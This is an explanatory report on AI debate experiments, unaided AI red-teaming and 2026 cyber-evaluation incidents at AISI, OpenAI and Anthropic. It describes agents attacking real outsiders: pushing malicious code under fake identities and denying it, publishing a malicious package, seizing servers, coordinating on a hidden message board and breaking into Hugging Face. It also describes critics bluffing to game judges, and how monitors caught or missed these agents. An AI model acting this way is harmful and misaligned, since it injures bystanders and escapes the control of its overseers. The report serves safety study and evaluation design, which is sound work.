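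Several other sensible-looking rules failed. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, reward hacking set in faster. When they made Alice write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. A critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The researchers could tell which rules worked because they had the true answers, which they wouldn't have for the tasks where they most want an AI judge.

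Letting Alice reply helped when the judge was weakened. The researchers did this by switching off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than fifty words. Bob then bluffed, often inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and easily swayed the judge. When Alice could reply, the weakened judge was more reliable, and its accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with Bob's critique alone. The reply gave no advantage with the normal judge.

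In a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), the critic did learn to exploit the judge. It condemned solutions in harsh language whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Alice's counterpart still became more accurate, but the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome to the set-up. Wells and colleagues used an easier collection of problems, most of which their model could already solve, which is apparently why they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, so their model still had much to learn about both solving and criticizing. Neither team tested these differences separately, so the explanation is a guess. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Bob exploited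 the judge too until the researchers imposed a word limit.

### Human and AI verdicts compared

If an AI judge is so easy to mislead, a person might seem safer. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. Judges chose an answer, read a finished debate, and chose again.

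| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (*p* = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

In the human experiment, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right afterward. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer lost it. The debate therefore seems to have done more than leave people guessing, which would have raised their accuracy to about 50% but made about half of those 38 lose the right answer. With so few people, the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so we can't be sure that they ended up better than chance.

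A single AI consultant did worse than debate. Among 80 people who questioned one, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so it may be due to chance. Gemma's fall is too large for that. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising aid for human judges and that developers should be wary of fully automated training. But even after the debate, most of the AI judges were right more often than the people, and Claude Sonnet 4 was still 21 points ahead. The models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so a debate could correct few of their answers and risked changing many that were already right. The human judges knew less, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for.

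Pooling verdicts helped people as well. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 did not gain significantly from voting, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When the researchers forced three copies to agree, accuracy dropped from 49% to 44% during the discussion. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so adding more copies helps little.

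Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people had firmer opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and each group gained about seven points. Over 448 consultancies, overall accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, but the consultant made the mainstream group less accurate (63.4% to 56.0%) and the skeptics more accurate (59.3% to 64.3%).

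GPT-4o, which also played the debaters, judged correctly 69.8% of the time, about the same as the people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when it judged using personas based on the participants, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and the debaters knew the persona and could adapt to it. When the debaters didn't know the persona, accuracy was 77.3%.

That small difference bears on the worry that a judge who reveals an opinion helps the dishonest debater. The debaters knew the judge's opinions from the start, and the verdicts were no worse. But the judge was only imitating people, and nobody had trained the debaters to win. A debater trained over thousands of exchanges, like Bob, might use the same information much better.

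### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it said whether it agreed and why. Unlike Bob, this critic did not have to oppose the solution.

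In three of the five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two it had no effect. The score averages the judge's performance on right and on wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything does badly.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the unsuccessful pairings. One judge in the unsuccessful pairings, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and mostly summarized the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because the two conditions always occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

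Kenton and colleagues ran into a similar obstacle when they trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to recognize wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A critic that can locate an error may still be of little use if the judge ignores its explanation or responds to it inconsistently.

### What is left for people to do

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of debates, audit the results and revise the rules, while AI judges evaluate the individual outputs. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read at the pace of training. The findings of Elasky and colleagues suggest one possible audit. Before using debate on a new kind of task, a developer could test on a sample with known answers whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's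 claims.

Some important tasks have no known answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses one example, research into whether an AI system is safe. A reviewer might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a different model is secretly pursuing its own goals. A debate can break such a question into smaller ones, but some of those will still need human judgement, and experts may disagree about them.

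Using a human judge doesn't remove the problem of reward hacking either. People have systematic blind spots, and a model trained on their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest selecting and training judges carefully and requiring AI systems to point out the decisions a result depends on, but they doubt this will be enough.

None of these experiments compared debates in which a person intervened with debates left alone. The nearest evidence is from preliminary runs in which Elasky and colleagues let an AI judge question the debaters. Letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference to accuracy, but an AI judge's questions may be quite unlike a person's.

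A fairly simple direct test would use mathematics debates in which the critic has started to bluff. In a randomly chosen half of them, a person would challenge the critic once before the verdict. Researchers could then use the known answers to check whether the challenge improved the judge's verdicts. A full training run with the same rule would show whether Alice became better at mathematics or Bob merely became better at answering the challenge.

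## Automated red-teaming with and without human help

An overseer who intervenes in a debate may improve the verdict, but in red-teaming even a useful hint can spoil the measurement. The run then tests the person and the machine together instead of the machine alone.

### Why evaluators leave the attacker alone

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, defines its "Critical" level partly by what a model does without human intervention. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A model that breaks in after an evaluator has told it which server to look at has met neither condition.

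Hints also distort success rates in a way that is hard to undo, because evaluators are most tempted to give them when the attacker is stuck. Suppose a model succeeds alone in 40% of runs and the evaluator offers a hint in the rest. If half of those hints lead to a success, the rate becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, and someone who sees only that figure can't work back to the 40%. An evaluator with more patience or worse hints would get a different rate from the same model.

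Human help before a run is less of a problem than help during it. An evaluator can write a better prompt, supply tools or allow more time, then use the same setup for every run and publish the details. Chouldechova and colleagues call such choices part of the conditions of a measurement. A hint given during a run depends on what one person happened to notice, so nobody can repeat it exactly.

The unaided success rate matters, but a criminal could steer the same model and might do better than the model alone. A team that wants to estimate this danger has to let people help the model, and should report that result separately.

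### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a hacking contest between machines in August 2016. Seven systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Each received programs it had never seen, looked for flaws in them, repaired its own copies and tried to break into its opponents' copies. The organizers also gave every team's repairs to its rivals, who could look for ways around them in the next round.

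Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, explains that an *air gap*, meaning the absence of any outside connection, kept anyone from helping or interfering with the machines in the contest. Brumley ran ForAllSecure, the company that built the winning system, Mayhem. The third-place team wrote in the hackers' magazine Phrack (2017) that existing tools captured only some of a hacker's skills and served as aids to a human, so excluding people would force researchers to automate the rest.

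Mayhem won the contest despite breaking down before the end. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) found from the contest's records that Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 of the 96 rounds because data was taking too long to reach it.

The scoring helps explain how. In each round, a machine's score for each program was

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100.

*Availability* ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked properly. *Security* was 2 if no opponent could break in and 1 if one could. *Evaluation* ran from 1 to 2 and rewarded successful attacks on others. A perfect machine earned 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 points per program. A machine that did nothing would still earn 200 points on a program that no opponent had cracked and 100 on one that an opponent had.

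But a system could lose points by repairing a flaw, because the repair might slow the program down or break one of its functions. Brumley's team thought that if a repair added more than 5% to a program's overhead, it might be better to leave the flaw in place. Computerworld reported that a rival system, Rubeus, slowed down after repairing a flaw.

From the round-by-round scores that fuzyll published, one can work out what the breakdown cost:

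| System | Whole contest | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 80,467 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 82,207 |
| Mechaphish | 254,452 | 79,797 |
| Imaginary machine that does nothing | 258,500 | 80,600 |

Mayhem started its idle rounds almost 10,000 points ahead, and during them it outscored every opponent except Xandra, which gained only 1,740 points on it. Mayhem had built its whole advantage over a hypothetical idle machine in the first 36 rounds, and the two scored about the same after that. Repairing Mayhem therefore probably wouldn't have gained it many points, and wouldn't have changed the winner.

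The figures for the idle machine are probably slightly too favorable. As fuzyll points out, some attacks may have come after every real opponent had repaired the flaw. Those attacks scored nothing, but they would have worked on a machine that never repaired anything.

None of this was obvious during the contest, and an engineer watching a machine go silent with 30 rounds left would naturally want to restart it. A restart would have given first prize to a machine plus an engineer, in a contest meant to test whether machines could manage alone, which included whether they were reliable. The other six teams could fairly have asked for repairs too. Leaving the fault alone also kept the record unbroken, and because DARPA (2016) released the systems' code and the contest's data, outsiders could study the failure afterwards.

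DARPA again allowed no human help during the scored round of its AI Cyber Challenge final in August 2025. The finalists' systems, now built partly on large language models, looked for flaws in widely used open-source software and tried to repair them. Of the flaws the organizers had planted, the systems found 54 and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The machines no longer attacked each other, and a system that did nothing would have scored no points. In the 2016 final, a machine lost security points only if an opponent found the flaw, so a machine could score well by doing nothing.

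### A network with no planted way in

The strongest recent evidence on unaided attackers comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the hardest of these ranges so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute tested whether models could find and exploit a way in by themselves.

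The institute had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's post about the results, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), stresses that the models did this without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off.

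A model that succeeded in all twelve attempts could still fail sometimes. With a true success rate of 78%, it would have a run like that about one time in twenty, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. But even 78% would be a remarkable rate on a network that its builders had expected to hold out for much longer.

The network had automatic security controls but no human or AI defenders watching for the attack and responding to it. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. So the runs show that the models could find a way through fixed defenses, but not whether they could do it against an opponent who fights back.

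Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, by the institute's own account, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger allowance of text or different prompting. An evaluator who worries about underestimating a model can change these conditions and start a new series of runs, without helping in the middle of one.

### When to stop a flawed run

The institute's setup of the range also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started like an attacker who already had a foothold inside the company.

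How an evaluator should respond to such an error during a run depends first on who could get hurt. Zero Energy had no internet access, so the extra access led only to other parts of a simulation. But in a test by the security company Irregular on July 29, 2026, a misconfiguration let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, where they exploited a real domain that they wrongly treated as part of the test, CyberScoop reported. The AI Security Institute had an incident in its own cyber tests that month. An evaluator who sees an attacker reach a real system should stop the run immediately, regardless of the effect on the data.

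If only the measurement is at risk, overseers may have good reason to let the run finish. An error that helps the attacker makes its successes weaker evidence of what it can do, but makes its failures stronger evidence of what it can't. The two Astra models might have done worse if they had started outside the network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the head start, so it would probably have failed without one. Evaluators could keep its runs as evidence of what it couldn't do under those conditions. If an error hinders the attacker instead, the successes are the results worth keeping.

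Repairing the range while the attacker is working would be the worst choice. The model may already have used the extra access to learn about the network, and it would keep that knowledge after the opening was closed. The run would then represent neither an attack from the intended starting point nor one with the extra access throughout. Repairing the range between runs avoids this problem, but a change after the sixth of twelve runs leaves only six under each set of conditions. If the same error affects all twelve, the evaluator can at least compare them with one another and describe accurately what they measured.

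Whether to stop a flawed run also depends on the money and time needed to repeat it. At the median, a GPT-6.2 Astra run costs $168 and takes 15 hours, while building the range took five months. An evaluator who spots the error in the first hour may as well stop, repair the range, reset everything and restart, keeping a record of the abandoned run. If a slower model has already been running for forty hours, it makes more sense to let it finish and report the error. The institute disclosed the error when it published its results. In the next version, it plans to run separate tests for models starting outside the network and models starting with a foothold inside.

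The decision to stop a run must not depend on how well the attacker is doing. If an evaluator tends to find errors in runs that are about to succeed, and discards those runs, the measured success rate will be too low. GPT-6 Astra's unfinished twelfth run seems not to have biased the result this way, because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. Even if that run is counted as a failure, the model succeeded in 11 of 12.

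### Manual, automated and mixed attacks compared

The largest comparison appears to support leaving the machine alone, but it can't really settle whether human help improves the results. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges, made over 400 days on Crucible, a public platform where people try to defeat the protections of AI systems. Their employer, Dreadnode, runs the platform.

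The researchers counted how often a user who took up a challenge eventually solved it:

| How the user attacked | Share of challenges solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 69.5% |
| With automation only | 76.9% |
| With both | 63.1% |

Cases that combined manual work with automation had a success rate almost 14 points lower than purely automated ones. With 187 mixed cases and 160 purely automated ones, the margin of error on that difference is about 9.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

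How people ended up in each group is a much likelier explanation. Mulla and colleagues called a case mixed if the same user had at least one automated session and one manual session on the same challenge. Someone whose program succeeded at the first try had no reason to continue by hand, but someone whose program failed might well have done so, and the case then counted as mixed. The mixed group would therefore contain more of the harder cases even if manual work always helped. The label also doesn't mean that anyone steered a program while it was running, since a user could have tried by hand one day and written a program the next.

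The comparison between manual and automated attacks has similar problems. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attacking program were probably more skilled and more determined than other users. Many users were only looking around. Half made 18 attempts or fewer in total, and 41% never solved anything. The classification method made this worse, because the researchers began by labelling sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than a thousand as automated. A visitor who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure, so some of automation's advantage is due to persistence.

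They then used a statistical classifier and AI judges for the less obvious sessions, and counted a session as automated if any judge labeled it that way. They acknowledge that this probably mislabeled some manual sessions as automated.

Comparing attackers within each challenge removes some of the distortion, because they all face the same difficulty. Automation still did better on most challenges. On one, 56% of those who automated succeeded, while nobody succeeded by hand. Manual attackers did better on a few others, but often only a handful of people had used automation there, so these exceptions may mean little.

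People who succeeded by hand were also faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automation. This may be because human intuition sometimes finds a shortcut, but the data fit equally well with an explanation given by Mulla and colleagues, that people don't write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes.

Every program on Crucible had a person behind it who picked the challenge and decided what to try, so the label "automation only" is misleading about whether people are needed. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising approaches and leave the systematic testing to programs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also favors combining automation with human oversight. Both are plausible, but the Crucible data don't test them.

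In a proper test, researchers would give the same AI attacker the same time, budget and targets in every run, and let a person steer it in a randomly chosen half of the runs. They would have to account for the person's hours when comparing the results. They would also have to check which weaknesses were found with and without steering, because a person might not change the success rate but still lead the attacker to a weakness it would otherwise have missed.

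### Where people still add something

In 2016, people were still better than machines at attacking. After winning DARPA's contest, Mayhem entered a tournament against fourteen human teams and came last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, although Brumley notes that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Brumley credited people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scale. The two could complement each other. Members of a human team suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem did so in a fraction of a second.

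That division of labor now looks dated. Brumley wrote that a machine would look only for the kinds of flaw its makers had programmed it to find. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen in its ranges before. An evaluator who interrupts such a model to suggest where to look may well have less information than the model.

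People still have to choose the goal. Under DARPA's scoring in the 2016 final, fuzyll estimated that a machine that did nothing would have come third. Someone had to ask whether that was acceptable in a contest about automated defense. In the qualifying round, teams had lost points for leaving known flaws unrepaired, whether or not an opponent found them. Whether to keep that rule depended on what DARPA wanted to encourage, which the machines could not have worked out from their scores.

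People also have to decide whether a finding matters. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red-teaming has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should therefore support human judgement instead of replacing it. Parts of this judgement can be automated once someone has settled the criteria. DARPA's system automatically checked whether a repaired program still did everything it was supposed to. But an attack that makes a chatbot reveal a line of its instructions may be trivial in one product and serious in another, depending on what the instructions contain and who uses the product.

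People can choose the goal and criteria before a run and examine the findings afterwards without intervening while it is in progress, so the run still measures what the attacker can do alone.

Noticing unforeseen harm is the exception, since it can't wait until the run is over. In Irregular's test, the models mistook a real domain for part of the exercise, and someone who knew the test's boundaries could have corrected them. But a person would have to stay alert through 15 or 40 hours of an attack in which nothing is wrong most of the time. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review the stop conditions in tests that outside companies run on its models. A condition fixed in advance, such as halting the run at the first connection to an address outside the test, would work at any hour without giving the attacker information about how to succeed.

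## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests of July 2026

Halting a run at its first outside connection works only if the test forbids such connections. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed them in July 2026, when it tested whether seven AI models could retrieve protected data from two simulated networks. The models made 122 attempts in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they had internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

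AISI had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking, to find out the most the models could do. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. Until these tests, it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

### July 25 to 28: attacks on outsiders

Most of the runs went as intended, but between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

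The runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate and left behind accounts that later agents found and used. Nine runs in 43 may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behavior without finding what another agent had left.

The most serious run lasted about 34.5 hours, according to the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) excerpted. After the permitted methods failed, the agent decided on thin evidence that its target got software from a particular open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The project had nothing to do with the test. The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code, then used invented identities to press the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, to accept it.

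A member of the public grew suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned everyone that it was malicious. The isolation mattered because the agent briefly had access to that environment. The agent denied the accusation, then claimed to have made an honest mistake and tried to slip the code in again, but a maintainer rejected it.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the maintainer was a gate, since the code could not enter the project without their approval. But the maintainer was not an overseer of the test, because they had no power to stop the agent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent carried on after the warning until it used up its allowance of text. AISI found no evidence of real harm but acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical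 barrier". A maintainer with less time to review the code might have accepted the change.

### July 28: the alert and the stop

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the source of traffic. Within minutes, the evaluators began reading the agent's records, and they soon found the malicious proposal on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

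Evaluators normally let an attacking model finish, but here the harm could reach people who had never agreed to take part. AISI could repeat an interrupted run but could not undo a break-in to a stranger's computer.

Ending all the runs, not only the one that set off the alert, also made sense. After an hour the evaluators knew of one bad run, but they needed days to review all 122 and find the other nine. Because agents were picking up one another's accounts, any run still going might have continued what the first had started.

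AISI might have been able to steer the agent instead by telling it that the maintainers were real, but an evaluator dealing with a live attack could hardly have counted on that working. Anthropic later ran experiments using the record of a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Anthropic found that making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did, and that only unambiguous proof made it stop. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

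Stopping the agents did not remove what they had already put online. The malicious proposal would have stayed on GitHub for someone to accept, so AISI worked with GitHub to take down what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. If the worst run ended because the agent had used up its allowance, the stop seems to have come too late to shorten it and could only prevent further actions in other runs.

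### Why the alert came so late

AISI took an hour to respond to the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the evaluation. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, which detected the unusual traffic but not the attack on the maintainers. If the agent had contacted the maintainers over an ordinary connection, AISI might not have noticed until someone read the records or a victim complained.

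AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions at all, but not that they attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, calls the experiment reasonable practice in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but says that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

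Errors in the tasks made matters worse. In some runs, AISI's instructions prohibited the agent from using the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with these faulty instructions. The errors can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents attacked outsiders even though they had the instructions they needed. But an evaluator who spots an error that makes the task impossible loses almost nothing by stopping the run, because it can't measure whether the model is able to solve the task.

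Data from a similar incident at OpenAI suggest that leaving an agent stuck on such a task is also risky. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which asks models to exploit flaws in software. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

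(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI found that agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the message board. This complicates the case for patience, because although more time gives a fairer measure of the most a model can do, a model that has run out of legitimate ideas may spend the extra time on illegitimate ones. An evaluator can at least set the time limit before the run.

### OpenAI: alerts without a stop

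The OpenAI incident did more damage than AISI's, and staff had several chances to stop it. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on it. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access.

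On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity overwhelmed the server, which failed on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, closed the openings they had found and let the cyber tests resume on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

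Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems before it knew where the agents came from, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI's next alert came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37, and in the meantime agents took control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in only on July 20.

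The decision of June 27 looks bad in hindsight, but network scanning is roughly what one expects from a model in a hacking test, and the responders may have taken it for normal behavior in the wrong place. Stopping that one run might not have protected Hugging Face anyway. OpenAI did pause its cyber tests in early July, and the agents found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI needed a pause long enough to work out why agents in separate runs were cooperating. The on-call responders had identified the message board in June, but more than a week later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not realize it existed.

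OpenAI has since made pausing the default. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively, within 30 minutes of a serious alert, that the alert is false. On June 27 the responders had confirmed the activity was real, so under this rule they would presumably have paused the run. On July 19 the pause would have come about five hours sooner.

The rule will interrupt some harmless runs, but that is often a small price. If *p* is the probability that an alert is genuine, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of pausing, then pausing is worthwhile when

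*pH* > *C*.

Suppose a pause wastes one run costing $168, the typical cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, and only one alert in a hundred is genuine. Pausing is still worthwhile if a genuine incident would do more than $16,800 of harm. Pausing hundreds of runs at once raises that threshold, and so does delaying work that other people depend on.

### Anthropic: break-ins that nobody noticed

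OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests, and it stopped all the tests that same day after seeing signs that its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The earliest dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

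All three happened in test environments run by Irregular, where OpenAI's models also reached a real domain. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The runs involved each lasted between 10 and 34 hours without any human message to the model.

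In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The package was available as soon as the agent uploaded it, whereas the code on GitHub had to get past a maintainer. A team that responded as quickly as AISI would still have been too late for some of those 15 systems, so the only reliable intervention would have been to block the upload.

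In another incident, the model identified its target as real and stopped by itself. Anthropic at first found this encouraging. But when its researchers restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. That description fits the AISI and Anthropic cases fairly well, but OpenAI's case is less simple. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the people who received it let the run continue.

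### Monitors that can stop a run

All three organizations have now introduced live monitoring. AISI's system can flag or block actions outside the test's limits. OpenAI uses AI monitors that examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier with more authority, which checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person, who decides whether to resume the run. A false alarm interrupts a run unnecessarily, but a real attack doesn't continue while someone decides what to do.

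That order matters because people sometimes dismiss real alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if the staff it pages don't respond.

Monitors can also be wrong. When Anthropic tried its new tools on the old incidents, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. AISI's alert in July came from network traffic, which looks the same whatever the model writes about it. That is a good reason to monitor actions as well as reasoning. The good results also deserve some caution, because both companies tested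 their monitors on incidents they already understood, and the next one may look different.

### What the agents believed

AISI warns against reading too much into the incident. It saw a few events under unusual conditions, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort, and it can't say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. AISI was also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent at one point reasoned that GitHub was probably real, but the agent still appears to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

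AISI's researchers later ran Mythos 5 through simulated versions of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own incidents. In July it had attributed the attacks largely to the models' mistaken belief that everything was simulated, but in September it withdrew that explanation because it relied too heavily on what the models had written about themselves.

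An overseer can decide whether to stop a run without settling what the agent believed, because a maintainer who installs malicious code suffers the same harm either way. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

In October, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better in tests based on AISI's incident. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognized a test. If so, the improvement could disappear against a real target. Even if the improvement is real, a 30% rate is far too high for an evaluator to leave such a model unwatched on the open internet.

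### Changes by October

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had added the live monitoring, tightened its control of internet access and revised how it designs its tests, and was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Evaluators must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. They must also check that a task can be solved by the intended route, which should reduce the pressure that pushed agents toward outsiders.

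These remedies act mostly before a run starts, but they also make it easier to stop one. When AISI allowed open internet access, a monitor had to tell a legitimate download from an attack. With access limited to a few named addresses, evaluators can again halt a run as soon as it connects to any other address.

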